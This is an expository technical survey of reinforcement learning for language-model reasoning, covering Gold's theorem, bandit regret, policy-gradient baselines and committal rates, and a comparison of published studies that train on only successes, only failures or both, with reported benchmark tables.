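Gold's theorem doesn't rule out success-only training for an actual network, because the theorem requires an infinite class of languages. A network with a fixed number of parameters, stored at finite precision, can represent only finitely many policies, and correct examples are enough to identify any language in a finite class in the limit. This guarantee has little practical value, though, because the number of policies is enormous.

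Johnson makes a related objection to using the theorem as evidence about how children learn to speak. Gold's learner must cope with every possible order of examples and has unlimited time. Children learn from ordinary speech, by one estimate after about 4.3 million sentences. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but causes no practical problems for real calculators.

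Successes also give a language model some indirect negative evidence, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others, including wrong answers the model has never sampled. Johnson points out that this evidence cannot overcome Gold's theorem, but in ordinary conditions it can help a learner correct a guess that is too broad.

Information in the marks may also never reach the gradient. If 64 answers are equally likely to be correct and a model tries eight different wrong ones, the eight failures together carry 0.19 bits, but GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deals with such groups by adding successes from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the method fine-tunes the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems that the model solved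 rarely or never in 256 attempts, then continues with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The method also selects the training problems by difficulty, so the worked solutions may not explain the whole gain.

Failure-only training with a baseline of 1 has the opposite problem, because its updates can be much larger than the information justifies. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times, the failures rule out only that answer, but training pushes the model away from it eight times.

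## What does bandit theory say about a confident policy?

A model in training produces its own examples. If it assigns nearly all its probability to a wrong answer, it will produce that answer and fail many times, and rarely try another. Statisticians study this situation as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines (the arms) with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. For a language model, each possible response to a prompt is an arm. Regret is the total reward the gambler loses compared with playing the best machine every time.

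### How many failures rule out an option

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved how much failure a good learner has to accept. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) restates the result, over T rounds such a learner must try each inferior option at least

ln(T) / KL

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of the inferior option and those of the best one, and it is small when the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the best option succeeds 60 percent of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, an option that succeeds 50 percent of the time needs about 450 tries, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time needs about 17. The bound holds only in the limit of many rounds, so these figures are a rough guide. A learner that gives up on options sooner will sometimes give up on the best one after a run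 of bad luck.

Lai and Robbins also introduced the upper confidence bound (UCB). The learner adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. An option with 60 successes in 100 tries then scores about 0.90, while an option with one success in four tries scores 1.77. The learner picks the second option and returns to the first only after the second fails ten more times. This is called optimism, because the learner treats an option as good until its failures rule it out. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) compares UCB with a learner that explores at random. Regret grows like √T for UCB and like T^(2/3) for random exploration. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000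 against 10,000, ignoring constants.

A policy trained by policy gradients keeps no such counts. It samples options according to how likely they already are, with no bonus for those it has hardly tried.

### Where the probability goes after a failure

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the policy-gradient update for a softmax policy over a few options. With step size η, reward r and baseline b, the sampled option's logit changes by η(1 − π)(r − b) and every other option's logit changes by −ηπ(r − b), where π is the probability of the option whose logit is being updated. With η = 1 and b = 1, a failure (r = 0) therefore lowers the sampled option's logit by 1 − π and raises each other option's logit by that option's π.

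The table applies this to a policy with one right option, B, and two wrong ones. The success in the last row uses a baseline of 0.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After a failure on A | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| After a failure on C | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| After a success on B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

When an option fails, it loses probability, and more of that probability goes to the options that were already more likely. When A fails, it loses 16 percentage points, of which C gets 14 and B only 2. C was three times as likely as B but gains seven times as much, because the update also raises its logit more. If the model then samples C and fails again, most of the probability C loses goes back to A, leaving A at 0.64, B at 0.13 and C at 0.24. The two failures have raised the probability of B, the right answer, from 10 to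 13 percent, while one success would have raised it to 31 percent.

A failure on C makes the right answer, B, less likely, because nearly all of the decrease in C's logit is added to A's. Averaged over many samples, though, failures raise B's logit as much as successes do, as in the apple problem.

### A confident policy that is wrong

If the policy instead gives A 98 percent and B and C 1 percent each, a failure on A lowers A's logit by only 0.02. That takes A from 98 to 97.9 percent and B from 1 to 1.03 percent, whereas a success on B would take B to 6.7 percent. In the earlier example, one failure brought A below one half. Here it takes 37 failures on A in a row, and if A started at 99.98 percent, it would take about 3,300.

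On average, 100 samples from the policy contain 98 failures on A, one failure on C and one success on B. At the starting probabilities, the 99 failures together raise B's logit by 0.99, the same amount as the single success. There is also a 37 percent chance that 100 samples contain no success, in which case only the failures raise B's logit.

The single failure on C has a much larger effect than any failure on A. It raises A to 99.5 percent and cuts B from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes the same problem, in which a rare option with a negative advantage can distort the update out of proportion to its importance.

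A failure therefore changes the policy least when the failed option had a probability near 1, and most when that option was rare. The larger change is useful when the rare option is the one to remove. If an agent deletes the backups once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise spreads its probability over thousands of harmless methods, one failure lowers the logit of deletion by almost 1, which makes deletion about 2.7 times less likely.

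These figures use a baseline of 1 for failures. If the baseline is instead the success rate, here 0.01, a failure on A moves the logits only a hundredth as far. Under GRPO, the failure has no effect unless its group also contains a success, which is rare at this success rate.

### Same noise, different baseline

The usual argument for a good baseline is that it reduces the variance of the updates. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice of baseline matters even when the variance is the same. Two different baselines can give the same variance because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is equal at points equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline.

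They tested such pairs mainly with natural policy gradient, which divides the push on the sampled option by that option's probability. This removes much of the slowness described above. With a baseline of 1, four failures in a row, instead of 37, would bring the confident policy's probability of A below one half. But a positive advantage also pushes the policy toward whichever option it sampled, even a poor one.

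Chung and colleagues' main example has three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with about 88 percent of its probability on the worthless option, 12 percent on the middle one and 0.6 percent on the best. With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance one, the policy quickly put almost all its probability on one option, and in some of the 15 runs this was the middle one. With a baseline 0.5 above, all 15 runs ended at the best option, though more slowly. A low baseline gives most samples a positive advantage, so the policy repeats its recent choices, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. Behaviour is non-committal when the baseline is high, because most samples then have a negative advantage and the policy keeps moving away from its recent choices.

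The minimum-variance baseline itself sometimes led to the middling option. On this bandit, it provably does so with positive probability, while a higher-variance baseline reaches the best option with certainty. That baseline must lie between the best and second-best rewards, here between 0.7 and 1. Only the best option then has a positive advantage, so every sample raises its probability.

In a simpler experiment, a low baseline can also make a policy settle on the worse option. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, even the option worth 0 has a positive advantage. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on that option 5, 14 and 22 percent of the time, more often with larger steps. The same effect appeared in a small maze of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and one worth 1 in the farthest room. When the baseline was 1 below the minimum-variance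 baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

If a verifier gives only 0 or 1, any baseline strictly between the two separates successes from failures, so sampling a wrong answer never makes it more likely. Even with a baseline of 0, a failure leaves the policy unchanged. If the verifier gives partial credit, the policy can again get trapped, because a half-right answer can score above the baseline and become more likely when sampled.

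Chung and colleagues' remedy is to sample from a different policy that gives every option a minimum probability. If this minimum shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, natural policy gradient converges to the best option with any bounded baseline. Setting a minimum is practical for three options, but a language model has too many possible responses to give each one a meaningful minimum probability.

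### How quickly a policy can safely commit

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures this behaviour with a committal rate. Suppose the learner happens to sample the same option every time. If the probability of sampling anything else shrinks like 1/t^κ after t samples, the committal rate for that option is κ.

The critical value is 1. If the chance of sampling something else at step t is 1/t, the chance of drawing the same option from step 2 to step N is

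1/2 × 2/3 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

Suppose a learner keeps choosing one option, and from step 2 onward its chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t. The probability that it has never switched falls to zero over time, so it is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance is 1/t² instead, that probability never falls below one half, and the learner may repeat the same option forever. Mei and colleagues prove that if the exponent on t is above 1 for any worse option, the learner has a positive chance of never reaching the best one.

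Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate when rewards are positive, because every sample raises the option's logit by at least a fixed amount. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) shows that a value baseline lowers the rate to 1. This baseline is the policy's average reward, which is its success rate when rewards are 0 or 1. As the policy becomes sure of one option, its average reward approaches that option's reward, so the advantage shrinks and further samples hardly change the policy. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the improvement.

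With the policy's average reward as the baseline, natural policy gradient provably reaches the best option from any starting point with probability 1, and the gap between its expected reward and the best option's shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates. A confident policy eventually samples something better than its favourite, but in this setting it needs a few such successes to raise the average above the favourite's reward. After that, each sample of the favourite counts as a failure and lowers its probability.

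The guarantee gives little information about how long this takes. In one simulation with 20 options and very noisy rewards, the best option had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy started with 88 percent probability on the second-best option and took about 8 million iterations to shift away from it. The proof also assumes that the trainer knows the policy's exact average reward.

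Mei and colleagues show that the slowness is hard to avoid. Without outside information about which options are good, a method that treats the best option and at least one worse option alike can't both reach the best option with certainty and converge faster than 1/t. They suggest that this trade-off is why the results of practical methods related to natural policy gradient can vary so much between random seeds. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids the trade-off, but the trainer normally doesn't know where to set it. If options are marked 0 or 1 and at least one is right, the trainer knows in advance to set it between 0 and 1.

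A low committal rate doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle on the best option either. If the baseline is higher than the best reward, each option becomes less likely whenever it is sampled, so the policy never settles on one. The same thing happens in failure-only training on a prompt where every answer the model can realistically produce is wrong.

### When failures slow the escape

More recent work argues for ignoring some failures. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies policies that are nearly certain to choose a mediocre option. Worse options pull the average reward below that of the mediocre option, which gives it a positive advantage. In the paper's example, the options have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 1 percent probability on the best option and 94 percent on the worst. Ordinary policy gradient moves toward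 the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape, even without sampling noise.

Their remedy multiplies each option's update by a weight that depends on its advantage and on how unlikely it is. For the confident policy above, with the baseline at the success rate, a success on B gets a weight of about 0.99 and a failure on A gets about 0.5. In the extreme version, options with a negative advantage contribute nothing. Mei and Osband prove that this removes the trap near almost every starting point when the policy can adjust each option separately.

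This particular trap requires options worse than the favourite. With rewards of 0 and 1, nothing scores below a wrong favourite, so its average advantage is negative and the exact gradient always moves the policy away from it. Mei and Osband's method still helped in a test with rewards of 0 and 1. They first trained a small network to label every handwritten digit as the same wrong number, for up to 10,000 steps, and then trained it on rewards. Ordinary policy gradient ended with more errors the longer the bad training had lasted, while their method did equally well however long it had lasted.

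They also give an example in which ignoring failures is dangerous. An agent meets two situations equally often, and a single parameter sets the probability of a certain action in both. The action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other. Ordinary policy gradient drives the action's probability to zero. Without the negative-advantage terms, training settles at a probability of 1/11, so the agent keeps taking the action about 9 percent of the time and loses about 4 points per attempt on average.

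### Exploring final answers

A language model can write far too many responses to count each one, as UCB would require. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. On their mathematics questions, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. The researchers add a bonus to the GRPO advantage, proportional to

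1/√N

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. The bonus applies only to the reasoning before the answer, so the model can't collect it simply by attaching an unusual answer to the same reasoning.

The plain UCB bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the models to repeat wrong answers too often. UCB is meant for noisy rewards, but a verifier gives the same answer the same mark every time, so a single failure rules an answer out.

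They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. On the easier training set they used a constant of 1, so the bonus was never positive and only penalized repetition. Another version penalizes answers that appear more than once in the same group, regardless of the history.

The table compares these versions with ordinary GRPO for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. The two training sets are MATH and DAPO, which is harder. The scores are percentages averaged over several competition-mathematics tests and three runs.

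| Model and training set | Best pass@1: GRPO | Best pass@1: bonus minus constant | Final pass@32: GRPO | Final pass@32: bonus minus constant | Final pass@32: group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 | 24.2 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO | 21.8 | 24.3 | 36.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 | 39.5 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

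The gains are modest but fairly consistent. The largest gains, for Llama on pass@32, are the least certain because the GRPO scores there had standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.4 points across runs. The group penalty raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and left it at 2.3 on solved ones.

Subtracting a constant does not change the average update, but it raised the best pass@1 by 0.6 to 2.9 points over the plain bonus in all four settings. This agrees with Chung and colleagues' finding that a baseline can affect training even when it leaves the average update unchanged. The constant may not account for all of the gain, because the versions with a constant also switched off the bonus when every answer in a group was right.

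### What the bandit picture leaves out

In a simple bandit, trying one arm reveals nothing about the others. If this held for language models, exploration would be hopeless, even with few possible answers. Song and colleagues study a bandit whose K arms represent lines of reasoning and lead to a much smaller number m of final answers. They prove that if trying an arm reveals nothing about the others and only a few arms lead to the right answer, any learner may have to try a number of arms proportional to K before it finds one. But if a single try reveals every arm that leads to the same answer, the learner needs at most m tries to find all the answers, and its total regret over T rounds grows like √(mT log T).

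A third theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose one line of reasoning in 1,000 leads to the right answer. Without generalisation, the bound on the expected number of tries is 1,000. If the first failure with each wrong answer rules out 90 percent of the other lines of reasoning that lead to that answer, the bound falls to about 100. So the value of a failure depends heavily on how many similar failures it prevents. But the theorems assume a given amount of generalisation and don't show how much a gradient update on a real model produces.

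Generalisation can also do harm. GRPO makes no update on questions that the model always gets wrong, so if training on one question didn't affect the others, the model's answers to these questions would stay as varied as before training. Song and colleagues found that they became less varied, because training on solved questions had made the model more confident on unsolved ones too. The model eventually solved fewer training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. But successes on other prompts can also move a model away from a wrong answer to one prompt that it would almost never abandon by sampling on that prompt alone.

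Lai and Robbins assumed a fixed number of arms, but *Optimal UCB Adjustments for Large Arm Sizes* (2019) shows that a smaller bound is achievable when the number of arms grows with the number of samples. A language model has so many possible responses that it will never try most of them.

Long responses also change which baseline gives the least noise. That baseline is the failure rate, 1 − p, in Chung and colleagues' two-option bandit, but the success rate, p, for long responses whose successes and failures are equally noisy.

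Finally, regret counts a bad try as a loss that later gains can offset. UCB tries every option at least once, so an agent using it to choose among disk commands would have to run the one that deletes the backups before learning to avoid it.

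## What happens when a model is trained on only one kind of outcome?

Bandit theory covers one prompt and a handful of options. Researchers can test a language model directly by training it on only successes or only failures. Several groups have done this since 2025, and their results seem to conflict at first.

### Failures alone on competition mathematics

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on two open models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 7 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics. Qwen3-4B is smaller and has a "thinking mode" that writes out long reasoning before answering, which the researchers switched off. Both models trained on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, sampling eight responses per problem. A success earned a reward of +1 and a failure −1. The single-outcome runs left out responses of the other kind, so they used fewer responses than the GRPO runs. They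 also did not subtract the mean reward, since subtracting it from identical rewards would have left no update.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent. AIME 2025 is a harder test with only 30 problems.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Success-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
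| Failure-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Failure-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and came within a point of GRPO, even though no update rewarded a right answer. Success-only training did nearly as well on a single attempt. But with four attempts per problem, the success-only model solved fewer problems than the untrained one (81.6 against 83.7 percent), and with 256 attempts it left 8.8 percent unsolved, nearly three times as many as the untrained model. The failure-only model did no worse than the untrained one.

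The AIME results support the same conclusion, but much more weakly. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the five pass@256 scores correspond to 14, 13, 16, 15 and 17 solved problems. Each score also comes from exactly 256 samples per problem, so one lucky sample can decide whether a problem counts as solved.

The contrast was larger on Qwen3-4B, which gets 94.5 percent of MATH problems right on the first attempt in thinking mode. Failure-only training brought its non-thinking mode to 94.0 percent and GRPO brought it to 93.9, so both recovered an ability the model already had. Success-only training made the MATH scores clearly worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it strengthened the model's usual non-thinking style at the expense of better habits the model rarely showed in that mode.

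Part of the difference may come from problems that the model has already mastered. Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly, using each of two methods half the time. Each success-only update makes the sampled method more likely and the other less likely. These changes average zero, but nothing corrects a chance imbalance, so over many updates the model tends to settle on one method. Chung and colleagues saw the same committal behaviour with low baselines. Failure-only training doesn't change the probability of either method, because the model makes no mistakes on this problem.

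Failure-only training has a weakness of its own, which Zhu and colleagues report among their limitations. After hundreds of gradient steps, performance declined noticeably.

### A tenth of the weight on successes

To keep the benefits of failure-only training without the decline, Zhu and colleagues also rewarded successes, but multiplied that reward by 0.1 and left the penalty for failures at full size. This variant had the best or equal best pass@1 on MATH, lost almost nothing at 256 attempts, and did not decline in long runs.

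If successes are weighted a tenth as much as failures, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same update with a baseline of 10/11 and a learning rate 1.1 times as large. Failures therefore supply about 91 percent of the average update at every success rate. Lowering the weight on successes doesn't change the direction of the average update, but it reduces the random drift on mastered problems to a tenth.

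The first version of Zhu and colleagues' paper covered only Qwen models. The version published at NeurIPS adds a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its abstract describes failure-only training as a consistent improvement across the models tested. But according to an online summary of the published paper, every method made Llama worse, and failure-only training did the least damage. The summary is a secondary source, so the Llama result needs some caution.

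### The same test on three other starting points

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with harder training problems and a wider range of models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Besides Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Their baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards groups in which every response got the same score. On all three models, training on only correct or only incorrect responses did worse than training on both.

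| Model | Success-only | Failure-only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess | Reward fluctuated and some output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

In success-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base's responses gradually shortened until the model was guessing, giving only a final answer with no working. This training does not penalize wrong guesses. When trained only on failures, the same model kept moving probability away from its usual tokens, and some of that probability went to tokens that made no sense in context. Adam may have contributed by raising the logits of unlikely tokens.

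Tang and colleagues nevertheless agree with Zhu and colleagues that failure-only training can outperform success-only training on validation problems. In their runs on the distilled model, it did so despite earning less reward on the training problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failure-only training also roughly matched DAPO on pass@32. They object to treating the validation advantage as a general rule because it held for only one of their three models.

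Tang and colleagues also measured how much new text each method produced by counting short word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Failure-only training produced the most and success-only training the least. They interpreted this as the discovery of new ways to reason, but gibberish also raises the count, and failure-only training produced gibberish too.

### How much weight should successes get?

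Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both successes and failures, multiplying the advantages of one or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The results depended mainly on the ratio between the two weights, so doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures. Giving successes half the weight of failures produced the best validation results.

Halving the weight of successes is closer to Zhu and colleagues' factor of 0.1 than the numbers suggest, especially late in training, because the two factors apply to different quantities. GRPO and DAPO already give successes and failures equal total weight in each group, so halving the successes gives them half the total weight of the failures. Zhu and colleagues start from raw rewards, where a factor of 0.1 makes the ratio of the successes' total weight to the failures' 0.1p/q, with p the success rate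 and q the failure rate. This ratio is 0.17 at the untrained model's MATH success rate of 63 percent and 0.33 at the trained model's 77 percent, and it would reach about 0.5 at 83 percent.

Tang and colleagues also ran Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant as a comparison method. Averaged over five tests, it scored 37.4 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 36.3 for DAPO. On Qwen3-8B-Base it scored 45.3 against 44.1, and on the distilled model 60.9 against 60.1. Failure-only training broke down on the last two models, so a small weight on successes seems enough to prevent the damage. However, each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same five tests, so a run that collapsed later would still look good.

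### The case for successes alone

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* appears to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, since training only on successes came close to GRPO in accuracy. The researchers trained on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four responses per prompt, and averaged accuracy over three mathematics tests.

| Method | Responses used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
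|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Successes | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Successes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Plain REINFORCE | Both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without one-sided groups | Both | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with GRPO's clipped correction for stale samples. On the Qwen model, adding this correction gained 3.8 points, far more than the 0.2 points gained by moving from RAFT++ to GRPO, which also trains on failures.

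Plain REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, also penalizes every response in an all-failure group. On Llama, it ended 3.4 points below RAFT++. The variant in the last row removes all-failure and all-success groups and closes that gap. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* suggests that a reward based on the final answer is too coarse to justify penalizing a whole response.

Success-only training also learned faster at first, for about 100 to 200 iterations. Its entropy then dropped, and GRPO overtook it. The table gives only single-attempt scores, which would not show a loss of variety like the one Zhu and colleagues saw at high k. The two papers' single-attempt results roughly agree, since success-only training was 2.2 points behind GRPO on MATH in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

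Xu and Fang (2026) make a stronger claim for learning from successes in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*. They argue that there are so many possible wrong answers that penalizing a few teaches the model very little. Their method, POPO, discards failures and gives more weight to the successes that the model was already more likely to produce. It also keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights slowly follow the original's, and penalizes the original when its internal representations move too far from the copy's. An entropy bonus counteracts the loss of variety.

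They trained six models on about 40,000 problems and tested them with pass@8. The averages cover five mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO, average | POPO, average | GRPO, AIME 2025 | POPO, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.2 | 63.1 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.0 | 59.9 | 26.3 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.6 | 66.2 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
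| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 | 29.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 47.8 | 50.2 | 16.7 | 20.0 |

POPO has a higher average than GRPO every time, though the margins are small. In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.7 percent on AIME 2025 with POPO and 30.0 percent with GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. On the 500-problem MATH test, the same model scored 90.8 percent with both methods. The larger distilled model did slightly worse with POPO than with GRPO on three of the five tests. Xu and Fang suspect that this model's low entropy limits what it can find by sampling, and that its failures are more informative.

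Ignoring failures is also probably not why POPO does better. Xu and Fang removed its components one at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The full method averaged 37.3 percent. It averaged 32.9 without the preference for likely successes, 30.9 without the slow copy, and 31.7 without the penalty on representations. GRPO averaged 33.3 on the same tests. Every version with a component removed did slightly worse than GRPO, which suggests that the gain comes from these components.

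In another experiment, they put the failures back into training and got worse results. But this training made the failed responses more likely, along with the successful ones, so the experiment didn't test learning from failures.

### Why the two kinds may need each other

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains what is lost when a trainer drops one kind of outcome. In the apple problem, all eight answers contain the correct step 3 + 2 = 5. GRPO pushes this step up slightly for each of the seven correct answers and down strongly for the wrong one, and these pushes cancel exactly. The answers differ in the last step, where the minus sign gains probability and the plus sign loses it. Training only on successes would also make the shared step more likely, while training only on failures would make it less likely even though it is correct.

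With unlimited samples, the unneeded pushes would cancel on average in single-outcome training too, because pushes from samples without the shared step would offset them. But a real update uses only a few responses, and including both successes and failures for the same prompt removes much of the noise at once.

Cheng and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring the probability of every token before and after a single GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage, often losing probability in successful responses and gaining it in failed ones. These reversals became much rarer when the researchers left out the failures.

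Their formula for the change in the log-probability of token j explains how this can happen:

Δ log πⱼ ≈ (η/N) [ Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ ]

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of tokens in the batch, A is the advantage of the response a token belongs to, and g is the gradient of that token's log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own update. The second sums the effects of the updates on all other tokens in the batch, each in proportion to the inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ of the two tokens' gradients.

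For most pairs this overlap is close to zero. It is largest when the same token occurs twice in similar contexts and the model was unsure both times, because the overlap then contains the factor (1 − πⱼ)(1 − πₖ). This factor is 0.25 if the token had a probability of 50 percent both times, and 0.0001 if it had 99 percent. To check this, Cheng and colleagues removed such related occurrences from an update. In 75 percent of cases, the token ended up less likely than after the full update, compared with 50 percent when they removed random tokens.

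The researchers then compared a success-only update with a GRPO update from the same starting point on the same responses. The success-only update mostly raised the probability of symbols and other formatting tokens, which right and wrong answers share. GRPO raised more nouns, verbs and conjunctions, which express the reasoning. To test whether these tokens help, the researchers had the model finish its answer 256 times from just after a given token and 256 times from just before it. The tokens that GRPO raised led to right answers more often than the tokens it lowered, whether they came from successes or failures.

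The most direct evidence comes from a run that put successes and failures into separate mini-batches. The model still learned from every response, but its performance fell substantially. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues kept all the responses to a prompt in one mini-batch and waited for enough successes and failures before each update. This raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 37.8 to 45.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 31.9 to 36.1 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and from 49.1 to 50.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first gain is so large partly because ordinary training collapsed on that model. The balancing also discards some responses, so it may use more samples for each update.

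*ResRL*, a 2026 paper, raises a similar concern, that extra weight on failures may suppress what right and wrong answers have in common. It proposes a way to separate out this shared content before penalizing the wrong answers.

Zhu and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because failure-only training should have damaged the correct steps in wrong answers. It probably did little harm because a penalty barely lowers a token's probability when that probability is already close to 1. A model with extra training on mathematics probably assigns high probability to most routine steps. A general model assigns them lower probability, so the same penalties could do more damage, which would fit the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base.

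### Do the starting success rates explain the disagreement?

None of these papers compares the two kinds of training on one model at different starting success rates, so any answer is an interpretation. The most useful comparison is between two studies that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and colleagues found that training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO, while Tang and colleagues found that it fell short of DAPO. Tang and colleagues used harder problems, on which the model presumably succeeded less often at the start, though they don't report the rate.

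A lower success rate would hurt failure-only training by making its updates noisier and by making groups in which every response fails more common. With eight responses per prompt, such groups make up 0.04 percent of the total at a success rate of 63 percent, 17 percent at a rate of 20 percent, and 66 percent at a rate of 5 percent. Unlike GRPO and DAPO, failure-only training uses these groups in full. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, they were what harmed plain REINFORCE.

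The distilled model doesn't fit this explanation. In Xu and Fang's tests, it solved 90.4 percent of MATH problems within eight attempts before any further training, compared with 82.6 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yet training on failures alone made the distilled model worse, so a high starting success rate isn't enough for that method to work well.

The starting success rate is also uncertain because it depends on how the model samples. Cheng and colleagues measured rates from 49.0 to 73.6 percent on MATH problems for the same untrained Qwen3-4B-Base by changing only the sampling settings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.2 percent in Zhu and colleagues' test but 41.3 percent in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, which used a higher temperature, making sampling more random. Zhu and colleagues trained at that higher temperature too, so their model may have failed more than half the time at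 first.

Stale samples are another possible explanation. In exact on-policy training with small steps, neither kind of outcome should lower the success rate on average, and success-only training should not favour guessing over a method that succeeds more often. So something other than the average update must have caused the damage Tang and colleagues saw. They split each batch into 16 mini-batches, so the last update used responses from a policy 15 updates old. Zhu and colleagues made four updates per batch, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* used two. The experiments on science problems that showed no difference in pass@1 between the two kinds of outcome used only one.

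In these four experiments, the problems with single-outcome training grow with the number of updates per batch. This fits the large gain from RAFT to RAFT++, and it would also explain the distilled model's result, which the starting success rate does not. Tang and colleagues found a related problem when training with failures, which widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates responses and those computed by the software that trains the model. But the four experiments differ in their models, problems and length of training. The starting success rate probably accounts for some of the disagreement, and stale samples may account for at least as much.

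## How does the model's entropy change the value of failures?

In the runs that went wrong, the same model narrowed to bare guesses when it trained only on successes and drifted into garbled text when it trained only on failures. Entropy falls when a model narrows this way and rises when it drifts, so a trainer who watches entropy may be able to tell which outcome needs more weight.

A model's starting entropy comes from its training before reinforcement learning. Its entropy then changes during the run, partly because of how the trainer weights successes and failures. Nearly all the experiments on this question varied this weighting and measured entropy during training. None compared versions of one model that differed only in starting entropy.

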